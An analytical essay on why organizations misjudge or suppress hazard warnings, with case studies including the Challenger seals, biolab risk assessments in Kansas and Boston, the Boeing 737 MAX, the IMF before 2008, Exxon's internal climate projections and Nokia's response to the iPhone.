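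Vaughan's account explains well why NASA was still using the seals in 1986, but it explains less well why Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation in about half an hour, during a call with their customer. Her account is compatible with an explanation based on schedule pressure, because such pressure can also act slowly. Feynman thought engineers often could not work fast enough to meet both the launch schedule and the original safety criteria, so people gradually relaxed the criteria, often with arguments that seemed logical.

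He found a clear example in the engines' turbine blades. The original rule seems to have been that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. Inspectors then found cracks in some blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which left no margin, and people argued that a cracked blade had not failed unless it broke.

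### The Kansas animal disease laboratory

The Department of Homeland Security wanted to study foot-and-mouth disease at a new laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, a hub of the livestock trade. The disease infects nearly every animal exposed to it, and the United States has not had an outbreak since 1929, according to *Biological Research* (2009), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO doubted the department's analysis of how the disease might spread. Congress then ordered the department to assess the risks of the site, asked the National Research Council, which organizes expert reviews for the US national academies, to check the assessment, and blocked construction money until the review was complete.

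In 2010 the department described the risk as "extremely low" compared with the risk of the virus arriving from elsewhere. In the National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*, the reviewers objected that the department had never estimated the risk of arrival from elsewhere. They combined the department's own figures over the laboratory's 50-year life and found a nearly 70% chance that the virus would escape and cause an infection outside, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion.

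If the risk is the same every year, 70% over 50 years is about 2.4% a year (1 − 0.3^(1/50)), or 1 in 42. The department had not added up the risk over the laboratory's lifetime, and an annual figure split among several escape routes can look small. The reviewers thought the true risk could well be higher than 70%. The assessors had left out, among other things, the daily washing of animal pens, which would throw virus into the air, and the veterinary clinics next door, which treat large numbers of sick animals.

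The department and its contractors published a revised assessment in 2012. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) reports that they considered 142 events that could release the virus and estimated the total chance at about 0.11% over 50 years, or 1 in 46,000 a year. The estimated annual risk had fallen by a factor of about 1,100 since the earlier assessment.

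The estimated risk from ordinary operations had fallen even further. The assessors judged that earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times more likely to release the virus than operations were. That puts the chance of a release through human error, faulty equipment or other operational failures at roughly one in a million a year. Yet in 2010 the assessors had identified people and contaminated objects as the most likely ways for the virus to get out, and the virus had escaped from a British laboratory as recently as 2007.

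The National Research Council's *Evaluation of Accident Event Modeling* (2012), a chapter of the same review, examines some of the assumptions behind the new figure. The table lists several of these assumptions and the reviewers' objection to the assumed rate of human error.

| Input | Revised assessment | Reviewers' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Respirator use | Staff always wear one when working with infected animals | This is not the policy at other foot-and-mouth laboratories |
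| Respirator failure | 2.5% | The study cited in support found about 75%, among workers after a hurricane |
| Virus in spilled samples | 36,000 infectious units per millilitre | Usually 100,000 to 10 million, and sometimes 100 million |
| Virus in the air of animal rooms | Taken from two studies of exhaled virus | At least four other studies found much more, and urine, feces and feed dust also release virus |
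| Human error | Several times rarer than among similar workers elsewhere | The assessors gave little justification |

Workers without respirators, who might breathe in virus and carry it out, accounted for about half of the 70% chance in the 2010 figures. The reviewers suspected that the department had introduced the respirator rule for this reason. But removing that route completely would only halve the annual risk, leaving a chance of about 45% over 50 years, so most of the reduction had to come from other assumptions.

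The assessors multiplied many inputs together, so if four were each ten times too low, the result would be 10,000 times too low. They nonetheless described their values as conservative, meaning they erred on the side of caution. They also treated all events as independent, but a single power failure, for example, could disable several safeguards at once.

Some of the errors overstated the risk instead. The reviewers thought the assessors had chosen the wrong measure of ground shaking, which made their estimate of the earthquake hazard perhaps 20 times too high, and had ignored how well the building would resist tornadoes. The 2010 figures may also have exaggerated the danger from workers without respirators. In later experiments with a couple of strains, showering and changing clothes were enough to stop people from carrying the virus between animal rooms. The 70% was therefore not reliable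 either, and the reviewers did not offer their own estimate.

Design changes justified some of the reduction, but nobody could tell how much. The building plans were 65% complete by the time of the revision. The reviewers considered them sound and stressed that flaws in the assessment did not mean the building was poorly designed. However, the assessors had not clearly included the new design, including its tornado protection, in their calculations. They had also assumed that much better systems for detecting and controlling an outbreak would exist by the time the laboratory opened.

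The reviewers called the revision a substantial improvement, with more suitable methods and clearer explanations, but concluded that it was "technically inadequate in critical respects" and not a sufficient basis for judging the risk. According to the National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions* (2012), the methods were generally acceptable, but some of the assessors' assumptions were not.

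### The Boston University laboratory

In Boston, the main problem was the assessors' choice of which dangers to study. In 2003 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, awarded Boston University Medical Center $128 million to build a laboratory in the city's South End. Part of the laboratory would handle viruses such as Ebola at biosafety level 4, the highest level. NIH was the main funder and also assessed the risk.

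NIH's first assessment found the risk to the community negligible. Residents sued, and a state court overturned Massachusetts's approval of a separate report by the university. The state then asked for at least one more worst-case scenario, involving an accidental or malevolent release, and for a comparison with a less crowded site. In a new draft published in 2007, NIH concluded that the South End was at least as safe as alternative sites in less populated areas, according to Boston University's *Scientists Fault Report on NEIDL*.

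Reviewers for the National Research Council (2007) called NIH's draft "not sound and credible". NIH had modelled the release of Ebola, Sabia, monkeypox and Rift Valley fever viruses, but left out more contagious diseases, such as SARS, influenza and pneumonic plague, which scientists often study at level 3. The reviewers pointed out that a virus belongs at level 4 because it is deadly and untreatable, not because it spreads easily. An escape from a level 3 room could therefore be more dangerous to a city than one from a level 4 room.

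The choice of viruses largely determined the comparison between sites. If each patient infects an average of 0.1 other people in a city and 0.04 in a village, one initial infection leads to a total of about 1.1 cases in the city and 1.0 in the village, so the location hardly matters. With a virus 20 times as contagious, each patient infects two people in the city and 0.8 in the village. After five rounds of infection, the total is 63 cases in the city and about four in the village. NIH's model assumed very low transmission everywhere and did not account for population density.

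NIH also left out deliberate releases. When the reviewers asked why, it replied in *National Institutes of Health's Technical Clarification Responses to Questions* that Massachusetts had never sent it that request and that the draft had not tried to define "worst case scenario". The draft's scenarios also began after a virus had escaped. Some of the gaps may have come from listening to the public. NIH had held three public meetings to help choose scenarios, and the suggestions included accidents with Ebola and a poxvirus. The reviewers praised the consultation but thought it had apparently led NIH to choose the wrong viruses.

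It took NIH until 2012 to finish the replacement. It appointed a panel of 16 outside experts and asked the National Research Council to review the work as it progressed. In 2010 the council's reviewers objected that the contractor had used expert opinion to make up for missing data, as Boston University's *NRC Finds Flaws in Draft of NEIDL Risks* reports. The final assessment was 2,717 pages long. The reader's guide to NIH's *Final Supplementary Risk Assessment for the Boston University National Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012) describes several additions:

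- The assessors studied 13 pathogens, including SARS, plague and the 1918 influenza virus. They had enough data to calculate the risk for only four and assessed the others qualitatively.
- They considered several hundred events that might release a pathogen, including malevolent acts, and estimated how likely a release was.
- Where they had no definitive data, they used estimates at the higher end of the available range.

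The reader's guide again described the risk to the public as low, according to The Daily Free Press, the university's student newspaper. NIH then reaffirmed its decision to help pay for the laboratory. Adding the missing scenarios had not overturned the original conclusion, and the 2007 reviewers had expected that the risks might be low at all three sites. NIH may have been right in 2007, but its draft didn't give good grounds for believing so. The final assessment had more outside scrutiny but the same sponsor, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

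### Honest optimism and strategic misrepresentation

Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation, in which forecasters give a more favourable figure than the one they believe, usually to get a project approved. In a 2002 study of 258 transport projects, he and his colleagues found that costs exceeded estimates in almost nine out of ten, and that forecasts had not improved in 70 years. They argued that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes.

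This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Each forecast may come from different people who never hear how earlier ones turned out. Governments may also tend to approve the projects with the lowest cost estimates, so approved projects would run over budget on average even if every forecaster were honest.

Feynman considered much the same two explanations for the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. They might have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection to keep its funding, or they might have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. NASA's decision to fly Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, on Challenger is some evidence that they were sincere, because managers who privately expected to lose one flight in 100 would have had good reason not to send her. The history of Apollo complicates this, because when officials stop calculating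 risks to avoid alarming the public, their successors can be sincerely unaware of those risks.

The Kansas department had a clear motive, since it could not spend construction money until it had produced a new assessment. At times its assessors chose the lowest available value even though other data implied a higher risk. But they overestimated the risk from earthquakes and tornadoes, and the department had supplied the figures from which the reviewers derived the 70%. A department trying to deceive people would probably have done neither. The assessors may have looked harder for mistakes in inputs that produced alarming results than in those that produced reassuring ones. They could have done this without choosing any value they believed was wrong.

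The evidence from Boston is also ambiguous. At a public meeting in 2007, NIH's lawyers stopped its scientists from answering the reviewers' questions, citing restrictions in the environmental review process. NIH might have been hiding weaknesses in its draft, or its lawyers might have been cautious because of the lawsuit. On the day the reviewers published their criticism, Boston University Medical Center (2007) offered to help document that the South End was at least as safe as the alternatives. It had therefore settled on the conclusion before NIH had repaired the analysis, but it said so openly, which suggests confidence more than deceit.

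In both the Shuttle and Kansas cases, people treated a requirement as evidence. NASA's officials argued that a crewed vehicle was necessarily reliable, and the Kansas assessors assumed that respirators would fit because the laboratory would require them to fit. This reasoning doesn't quite fit either of Flyvbjerg's categories, because people who use it may sincerely believe a figure that nobody has really estimated.

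### What inquiries leave out

These cases are a poor guide to how often managers underestimate risk, because each became known through an accident or a dispute. Suppose the managers of 100 projects each estimate the annual chance of an accident at 1%. The true chance is 0.1% for half of the projects and 10% for the other half, so equal numbers of managers are too pessimistic and too optimistic. The optimists' projects would have about five accidents a year in total, and the pessimists' projects would have about one every 20 years. About 99% of accident inquiries would therefore involve a manager who was too optimistic.

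The Kansas and Boston cases were selected because they were controversial, not because accidents had happened. GAO and the residents objected because they already suspected something was wrong. The record also leaves out engineers' false alarms, such as objections to flights that then landed safely.

Feynman partly avoided this problem by examining parts of the Shuttle that had not caused the accident. The main engines had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, but he found that NASA had gradually loosened the rules for them much as it had for the boosters. By contrast, a separate group tested the flight software as if they were a customer trying to find fault with it, and everyone took errors at that stage very seriously. Feynman thought this work was of the highest quality, although the programmers worked for the same agency under the same launch schedule. Managers had recently suggested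 cutting back the tests because the tests seemed unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history.

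## Why staff keep warnings to themselves

Even when somebody notices a hazard and judges it correctly, the warning may never reach the people who could act on it, as happened before the Challenger launch. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is common, and that people knew about the hazards behind many famous disasters beforehand but didn't act on them. Disasters are a biased sample of hazards, though, so these cases may not show how common the problem is.

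### How researchers study silence

Safety culture is the shared habits and expectations that decide how an organization treats danger and the people who report it. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires, which in a hospital might ask nurses whether their manager overlooks recurring safety problems. The average answer for a ward or company gives its "safety climate", or how much staff think safety matters there at the time. Surveys are cheap, but someone who is afraid to report a hazard may also be afraid to criticise a manager in a questionnaire.

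A more direct method is to compare the incidents staff reported with a count from another source, such as patients' charts or insurance claims. If the other source is more complete, the gap shows how much went unreported. Researchers also use the records of official inquiries.

### Deciding whether to speak

Someone who notices a hazard has to decide whether it is serious, whether it is their job to report it, whether reporting it will change anything, and whether they will suffer for it. *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013) gives some idea of how people answer these questions. The researchers posted a survey to 614 members of an American union, mostly plumbers and pipefitters, and 135 replied. Of these, 36 had at some point failed to report an injury at work. The table sorts some of their reasons by the four questions;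 workers could choose more than one reason.

| Question | Reason for not reporting | Share of the 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it serious? | The injury was small | 72% |
| | Pain is a natural part of the job | 47% |
| Is it my job to report it? | Not sure that work caused the symptoms | 36% |
| Will anything change? | The medical service is not helpful | 0% |
| What will it cost me? | Contractors might not hire me again | 25% |
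| | I might lose my current job | 22% |
| | The foreman might call me a complainer | 17% |
| | Management discourages reporting | 8% |

Nine workers feared for their next job, while three said that management discouraged reports. This fits the idea that most pressure is unstated, although the numbers are small. The most common reason for not reporting was that the injury was small, which may be honest but is also easier to admit to than fear.

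Few of the reasons on the list concerned whether reporting would change anything, but *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* includes managers' failure to respond to earlier reports among the reasons American workers gave.

Someone who weighs up whether to report a hazard will speak only if the chance that a warning changes something, multiplied by the value they place on that change, is greater than what they stand to lose by speaking. If managers ignored an engineer's last two warnings, she may put that chance at 5% instead of 50%, and the next hazard would have to matter ten times as much to her before she took the same risk. A confidential hotline reduces what she stands to lose but does not make her warning more likely to change anything. The management researcher Charalambos Iacovou warned in Carrier Management (2014) that executives who don't take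 warnings seriously make their employees even more reluctant to report bad news.

### Bad news and status reports

People hesitate to pass on bad news even when they face no obvious penalty for it. In a 1970 experiment by the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, participants learned that another participant, Glen, needed to phone home about some news, which was either good or bad. They were more likely to tell him what kind of news it was if it was good. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that Rosen and Tesser designed the experiment to exclude other influences, such as an existing relationship with the recipient or an obvious penalty for the messenger. According to a student's summary by Vaswani (2014), all but one participant passed on the message once Glen prompted them. If that is right, a sponsor could learn a good deal by asking.

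People are also reluctant to pass on bad news to someone they have never met. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports an experiment in which researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities, as if someone had lost them. People who found the cards returned fewer of those with bad news, but only when the message was important. This happened in every city except Madrid.

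At work, the person who receives a warning is often a manager who can affect the messenger's career. *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) examines what project managers tell their superiors. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) summarizes research on the subject. In a passage that Shyam (2014) reproduces, it describes a study of 56 experienced software project managers who wrote biased reports 60% of the time. The bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so over 40% of all reports made a project look better than it was, and under 20% made it look worse.

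Optimism can build up as a report moves through an organization. If three managers in a row each had an independent 40% chance of making a report rosier, only about 22% of reports (0.6³) would reach the top without added optimism. A superior who knows that reports tend to be rosy might discount them, though this would be unfair to the managers who report accurately.

Status reports mostly cover schedules and budgets, and a late project is not necessarily dangerous. But bias may be worse on projects where it matters more. Anandasivam and Premm (2009), in *Biased project status reports*, surveyed 91 professionals who had worked on government computer systems, and found that they were more likely to bias their reports on large, important and weakly controlled projects. In the postcard experiment, too, people were reluctant only when the message was important.

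### Hospital units that recorded more errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators counted errors using patients' charts, daily visits and confidential reports from staff. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a questionnaire about their units.

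The counts ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, and staff in the units with more errors tended to rate their nurse manager highly. The correlation between error counts and ratings of the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Edmondson concluded that staff in well-led units were probably more willing to report errors, not more likely to make them.

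Several findings supported her interpretation. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching, compared with 0.31 for errors that also appeared in the chart review. Harmful drug reactions that nobody could have prevented, and that staff therefore had no reason to hide, showed no relationship with leadership. A second researcher, who had not seen the error counts or the survey, observed the units and ranked them by openness. That ranking closely matched the error counts, with one exception. Harvard Magazine quotes a nurse from one of the stricter units who said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

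With only eight units, though, the true correlation with coaching could be anywhere from near 0 to about 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance. Staff's answers on whether their unit held mistakes against them correlated only 0.44 with the error counts, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also could not determine how many errors each unit had really made. The blind ranking therefore matters because it supports her interpretation without relying on the error counts or the questionnaire.

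Edmondson told the magazine that these differences came from small work groups rather than the whole organization, and depended heavily on particular doctors and nurse managers. A good average score for a company could therefore hide a team where nobody dares to speak up. Even a sponsor who sincerely wants to hear about hazards may not hear about them, because staff are afraid of their immediate boss.

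### Injuries missing from the official log

A research group at Washington State University points out that workers may not report injuries to their employer, and employers may not report them to the regulator. Tahira Probst, a researcher there, and two colleagues measured under-reporting by employers in a 2008 study of 37 construction firms. The firms' workers, about 2,400 in all, were building a semiconductor factory, and the factory's owner ran one insurance programme for the whole site. The researchers compared the injuries recorded in that programme with those in the logs that federal law requires firms to keep.

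Firms with a poor safety climate left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, while firms with a good one left out 47%. If the firms with a poor climate had 200 such injuries and the firms with a good one had 100, the logs would list 38 and 53, and a regulator who relied on them would send inspectors to the firms with fewer injuries.

A site can report few hazards because its staff keep quiet rather than because it is safe, and a rise in reports after a change of manager may mean that staff are more willing to speak up. Comparing minor incidents with serious ones gives a rough check. A firm can hide a sprained wrist more easily than a death, so a site with very few minor injuries relative to serious ones is probably missing some reports.

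The 81% and 47% figures come from a single building site. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a 2023 systematic review, found that under-reporting was common but that its measured level depended on the method. Nearly half of the injuries were missing even at firms with a good climate, so a bad culture cannot fully explain the gap. Some firms may have misunderstood which injuries they had to record.

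Managers can also encourage silence by rewarding low injury counts. Moore and colleagues describe an earlier study in manufacturing, in which 30% of workers said an injury had made them lose working time or restricted what they could do, but the official log recorded injuries for only 5%. Senior managers had set unrealistic targets for recorded injuries, and there was a safety bonus scheme. The managers presumably wanted fewer injuries, but workers and supervisors could meet the targets more easily by not recording injuries than by preventing them.

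### Boeing's certification staff

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017, partly through Boeing employees called authorized representatives. Boeing pays their salaries, but they check on the FAA's behalf that designs meet its requirements.

In 2016 Boeing surveyed these representatives, and 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", according to The New Daily (2020). A US House committee investigation made the figure public. It does not show how many hazards went unreported, because someone can feel pressure and still refuse to approve a design. It is also hard to judge without a similar survey at another manufacturer. But the representatives responded before either crash, so hindsight cannot have affected their answers, and people are more likely to play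 down pressure than to exaggerate it in their employer's survey.

According to AirInsight, the committee also found that authorized representatives had several times failed to tell the FAA important information about the MAX. In some of these cases, a representative had raised the concern inside Boeing. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the FAA sent Boeing letters in June 2019 and March 2020, both after the crashes, saying it was investigating possible undue pressure.

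The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, also describes a manager who did speak up. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, emailed the head of the 737 programme to warn that exhausted workers were bypassing procedures and to recommend a temporary halt to production. The programme head replied the next morning, promising that quality came before schedule, but Pierson waited more than five weeks for a meeting. Pierson recalled that when he said at the meeting that the armed forces would stop work in such a situation, the programme head answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson retired early in August.

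The committee blamed the crashes on design flaws, mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond, and failures by Boeing's management and the FAA. Pierson's warning does not show that production problems caused them. He had not worked on the design and did not know about its main flaw, a flight control system that relied on a single sensor. But any colleagues who knew how Boeing had treated his warning would have had less reason to send their own.

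### The International Monetary Fund before the 2008 crisis

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) belongs to its member governments, and one of its main tasks is to warn them of economic danger. Its largest shareholders are therefore both its sponsors and the subjects of its assessments. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) examined the IMF's work from 2004 to 2007 and found few clear warnings. The IMF had largely endorsed American and British financial practices. One of its regular publications mentioned some of the risks that later materialized, but only in general terms and alongside a reassuring overall outlook. The IMF also left advanced economies out of an exercise for finding vulnerable countries, although some board members had asked it to include them.

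The evaluators attributed this partly to groupthink, in which members of a group stop questioning their shared beliefs. IMF economists generally thought a major crisis in a large advanced economy was unlikely, so they could miss or underrate a hazard without hiding anything.

The evaluators also found that the IMF's culture discouraged dissent. An article on the economics site VoxEU describes staff censoring themselves when dealing with large shareholders, even when those governments applied no open pressure. The version in Berfrois adds that staff feared that disagreeing with the national authorities would hurt their careers.

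The evaluation did not measure how much each problem contributed. Self-censorship cannot explain why most economists outside the IMF, who had no career there to protect, missed the danger too. But IMF staff were much less complacent about smaller advanced countries. If their only problem had been a mistaken theory of finance, they would probably have made the same mistake about small countries as about large ones. Some small countries may have had more obvious problems, but the comparison suggests that the influence of large shareholders mattered.

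Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, warned of growing financial fragility in 2005, and Baker (2011) argues that people in effect ignored him. His case shows that the IMF did not silence everyone, but also that people may not act on a warning even from a senior official. A second 2011 evaluation, of the IMF's research, also found signs of groupthink. According to Duck of Minerva's *Groupthink at the IMF* (2011), academics and national officials thought the research reached "predetermined" conclusions.

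The evaluators tried to limit the effect of hindsight by asking whether the IMF had identified the growing risks, not whether it had predicted the crisis, but they still knew which risks to look for. The IMF had repeatedly warned that large trade and payment imbalances could cause a sudden fall in the dollar and a global recession. Had that happened, evaluators might have praised its foresight. In its reply, the IMF (2011) said it wanted frank discussion of vulnerabilities "at least in private" when public discussion was not possible, which might mean that governments hear warnings that banks and voters do not.

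### Whether culture scores predict accidents

Critics of safety culture research say that its surveys predict accidents poorly, and that people call a culture bad because an accident has happened. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give some support to both sides.

Sharon Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis found that workers in a better safety climate behaved more safely, but that safer behaviour was only weakly linked to fewer accidents. Jeremy Beus and colleagues reported in 2010 that injuries predicted an organization's climate better than climate predicted injuries. This supports the objection about hindsight, because workers who have seen a colleague get hurt may think less of their managers afterwards. Some questionnaires also inflated the relationship between climate and injuries by including questions about other things.

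Clarke, however, found that climate was consistently related to accidents only in studies that measured climate first and counted accidents later, so hindsight cannot explain those results. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Michael Christian and colleagues compared climate with personal factors such as safety knowledge and motivation, and found that the climate a work group shared had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. Beus and colleagues found that one part of climate, management's perceived commitment to safety, was the most reliable predictor of injuries.

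In these studies, the correlation between climate and injuries is often only about 0.2 to 0.3, so climate accounts for 4% to 9% of the variation in injuries. But injuries are rare and partly a matter of luck, so even a threefold difference in risk can produce a weak correlation. If half of all work teams average one injury in ten years and the other half average three, even a perfect measure of which teams are more dangerous would have a correlation of only about 0.22 with injuries in a single year. With a correlation that weak, though, a team's climate score is a poor guide to whether it will have the next accident.

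Under-reporting distorts these correlations as well. If workplaces with a poor climate hide more of their injuries, studies that rely on reported injuries will underestimate the benefits of a good climate, and may even find the opposite, as Edmondson did. Surveys that ask the same workers about climate and injuries can overestimate the benefits, because a worker angry with a manager may give negative answers about both. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury*, a 2024 study of Korean workers, found that climate and injuries were related, but it measured both at about the same time and cautioned that many workplaces avoid reporting injuries.

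Most of this research concerns injuries that have already happened, which leave traces in medical charts and insurance claims. A worry about what a new product might do in ten years leaves no record if nobody voices it. To measure silence about future hazards, researchers would have to ask staff in confidence what worries them and compare their answers with the company's official risk assessment.

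## What corporate foresight units saw and what their companies did with it

A corporate foresight unit is a team that studies long-run change and its consequences for the company. Its members scan for new developments, write scenarios and run workshops for managers. Because the company pays them to bring up distant dangers, they should have less reason to keep quiet than a plumber or a nurse. But most units are small and belong to a strategy or research department, so they report to an executive who has budgets and products to defend. Nobody can check a forecast for 2040 until then, and in the meantime managers tend to judge a unit by whether they find its work useful, which can include telling them about new markets.

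Staff outside foresight units do similar work. At Exxon, research scientists and a planning department gave the warnings, and at Nokia, people who followed the market did. Nokia's hazard was a competitor's better phone, which threatened the company rather than the public, but researchers have traced in unusual detail how warnings moved through Nokia.

### Ansoff's three filters

In 1975 the strategy scholar Igor Ansoff identified three filters that can keep an organization from noticing weak signals, which are early and ambiguous signs of change. Erdmann and Kimpeler, in *Debiasing with foresight*, describe them:

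- The surveillance filter is the limit on what an organization watches, since it has only so much staff and money.
- The mentality filter is the habit of judging new signals by past experience.
- The power filter is the effect of hierarchy and routine on which signals people treat as important.

Suppose a company makes photographic film. If nobody there reads computing journals, the surveillance filter keeps out the first reports of digital cameras. If an engineer reads the reports but decides the pictures are too grainy to matter, the mentality filter has stopped the signal. If the engineer is worried but the head of the film division keeps the subject off the agenda, the power filter has stopped it.

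The filters roughly match the three ways of missing a hazard (not seeing it, rating it too low and not passing it on), though power can also affect how people rate a signal. The filters cover only what happens inside an organization, and a company whose managers accept a warning may still keep it from customers.

Erdmann and Kimpeler designed a three-year study of digitalisation for Germany's Federal Environment Agency with these filters in mind. They ran automated searches of a large news collection to widen surveillance, and interviewed unconventional thinkers to challenge the team's assumptions. They also kept the daily scanning free of unwanted interference, gave weight to junior staff, and deliberately searched for signs of negative developments. These measures are sensible, but Erdmann and Kimpeler were assessing their own project and had no study without the measures to compare it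 with.

### Exxon's warming projections

In July 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, briefed the company's management committee on the greenhouse effect. He showed a graph of projected warming in which carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Over the next few years Exxon built its own climate models.

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), checked how accurate the company's forecasts were. They examined 72 scientific papers by company scientists and all 32 publicly available internal documents on human-caused warming that they knew of. Twelve of these documents and papers, dating from 1977 to 2003, contained 16 temperature projections. Company scientists produced 12 of the projections with models they built or ran themselves and took the other four from outside researchers.

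On average, the 16 projections were for 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04. Eighteen projections by academic and government scientists averaged 0.19°C, give or take 0.03. Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score for each projection:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of predicting no warming)

A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than predicting no change scores 0%. The company's projections averaged 67%, so their errors were about a third as large as those from predicting no warming. The projections from its own models averaged 72%, and the independent ones averaged 69%. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

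The study's best-known figure, that 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate, comes from a different test. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) were statistically consistent with the warming that followed. Some graphs contained several projections, and if each graph or table counts once, ten of 12 (83%) were consistent. Wide error bars make this test easier to pass, and the two of those 12 that failed were among only three with no error bars. Wide error bars do not raise the skill scores in this way, so the skill scores are better evidence that the company's scientists were competent.

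One of the projections was close to the work of a foresight unit. Exxon scientists made it in 1981 for a technology forecasting exercise that the Corporate Planning Department ran. The projection had a skill score of 82%, and it appeared in a 1982 briefing that was marked proprietary and circulated widely among managers. The hazard had therefore passed the surveillance and mentality filters and reached people with the power to act on it.

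The company's public statements were very different. The table sets some of them beside its own research.

| Subject | Company research | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| Climate models | Projections about as skilful as those of independent scientists | In 2013 the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, called models "not competent" |
| Carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million rather than 450 | About 1.3°C more warming, according to the 1982 projection | In 2015 Tillerson said, "We do not really know" what the difference would be |
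| When human-caused warming would become detectable | Around 2000, give or take five years, in documents from 1979 to 1985 | In 2004 the company said uncertainty still limited its ability to determine the human role |
| Global cooling | Black's 1977 briefing pointed to exceptional warmth | A 2001 press release recalled that people in the 1970s "were concerned about global cooling" |
| Carbon that people could emit from 2015 to 2100 within 2°C of warming | 251 to 716 billion tonnes; recent estimates are 442 to 651 billion | Supran and colleagues found no warning to investors or the public about this limit |

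At least some of Exxon's public doubt about global warming was deliberate. In a 1988 internal memo, J. M. Carlson described a public affairs strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. The news report *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* describes a 2017 study, co-written by Supran, of nearly 190 of the company's public and private communications. The study found that most of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming, while most of the public statements expressed doubt about it.

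ExxonMobil rejects this interpretation. When the 2023 study came out, a spokesman said that people who talk about what Exxon knew "are wrong in their conclusions". He pointed to a 2019 ruling in which a New York judge cleared the company and praised its staff's diligence. That case concerned what ExxonMobil told investors about its accounting for future climate rules, and the judge wrote that it was not a climate change case. The company had also objected that the 2017 study mixed the communications of Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. That is fair for some of the older comparisons, but the public statements in the table all date from after the merger.

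Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have both given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in them, so they are not neutral either. Anyone can check the projections against the temperature record, but choosing which public statements to compare them with takes more judgment. ExxonMobil may also hold unreleased internal documents with less accurate projections.

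Exxon's scientists got the warming about right even though they worked for an oil company, so a sponsor's interests don't always distort what its experts find. Their collaborators may have helped, since academics co-wrote 11 of the 12 in-house projections, and other climate scientists could easily have exposed a forecast that understated the warming. The company's scientists published five of the 12 documents that contained projections. Climate researchers could read these, but customers and investors were much more likely to hear the chief executive.

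### Nokia and the iPhone

Nokia sold 49% of the world's smartphones in 2007 and 34% in 2010. Vuori and Huy (2016) conducted 76 interviews with Nokia's top managers, middle managers and engineers and with outside experts to find out why the company failed to match Apple's iPhone. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, they concluded that fear had kept bad news from reaching the top.

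Warning of the iPhone got through Nokia's surveillance filter. A middle manager recalled knowing about the phone roughly a year before its launch, with "pretty good specifications". In a market review, staff flagged that Nokia had no touch-screen phones in development. The chief executive agreed, forwarded the email to his subordinates and asked them to act. Confidential documents from the time confirm that top managers gave the problem high priority.

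Many middle managers, however, thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked 3G, the faster mobile connection that Nokia's phones already offered. This was an example of the mentality filter, as they judged the iPhone by its radio technology, on which Nokia had long competed, when its advantage was its software. Top managers reinforced this view by playing down the iPhone in public to keep up the confidence of staff and customers. Middle managers had little contact with customers and tended to believe what top managers said.

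The warning about Nokia's own software never reached its top managers. The company's main operating system was old and hard to modify, and the people working on it knew that the schedules for new phones were unrealistic. Top managers feared competitors, shareholders and poor quarterly results, so they pushed for new phones quickly. Middle managers mostly feared their superiors. Interviewees described a chairman who shouted at people in front of colleagues, and an executive who pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Middle managers also feared one another, because a manager who criticised another unit in front of the chief executive could expect the same treatment later.

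Managers and staff then made the reports more optimistic at several points. Managers who doubted a deadline often stayed silent. One who objected said that somebody else always promised to meet it and that his own responsibilities were cut. Units running late waited for another to admit a delay first. Staff built demonstrations that faked progress and hid poor usability test results. One manager remembered a supervisor telling staff to move the data points on a chart before he presented it to executives. The top managers had little software expertise, so they could not tell from a demonstration how much work remained.

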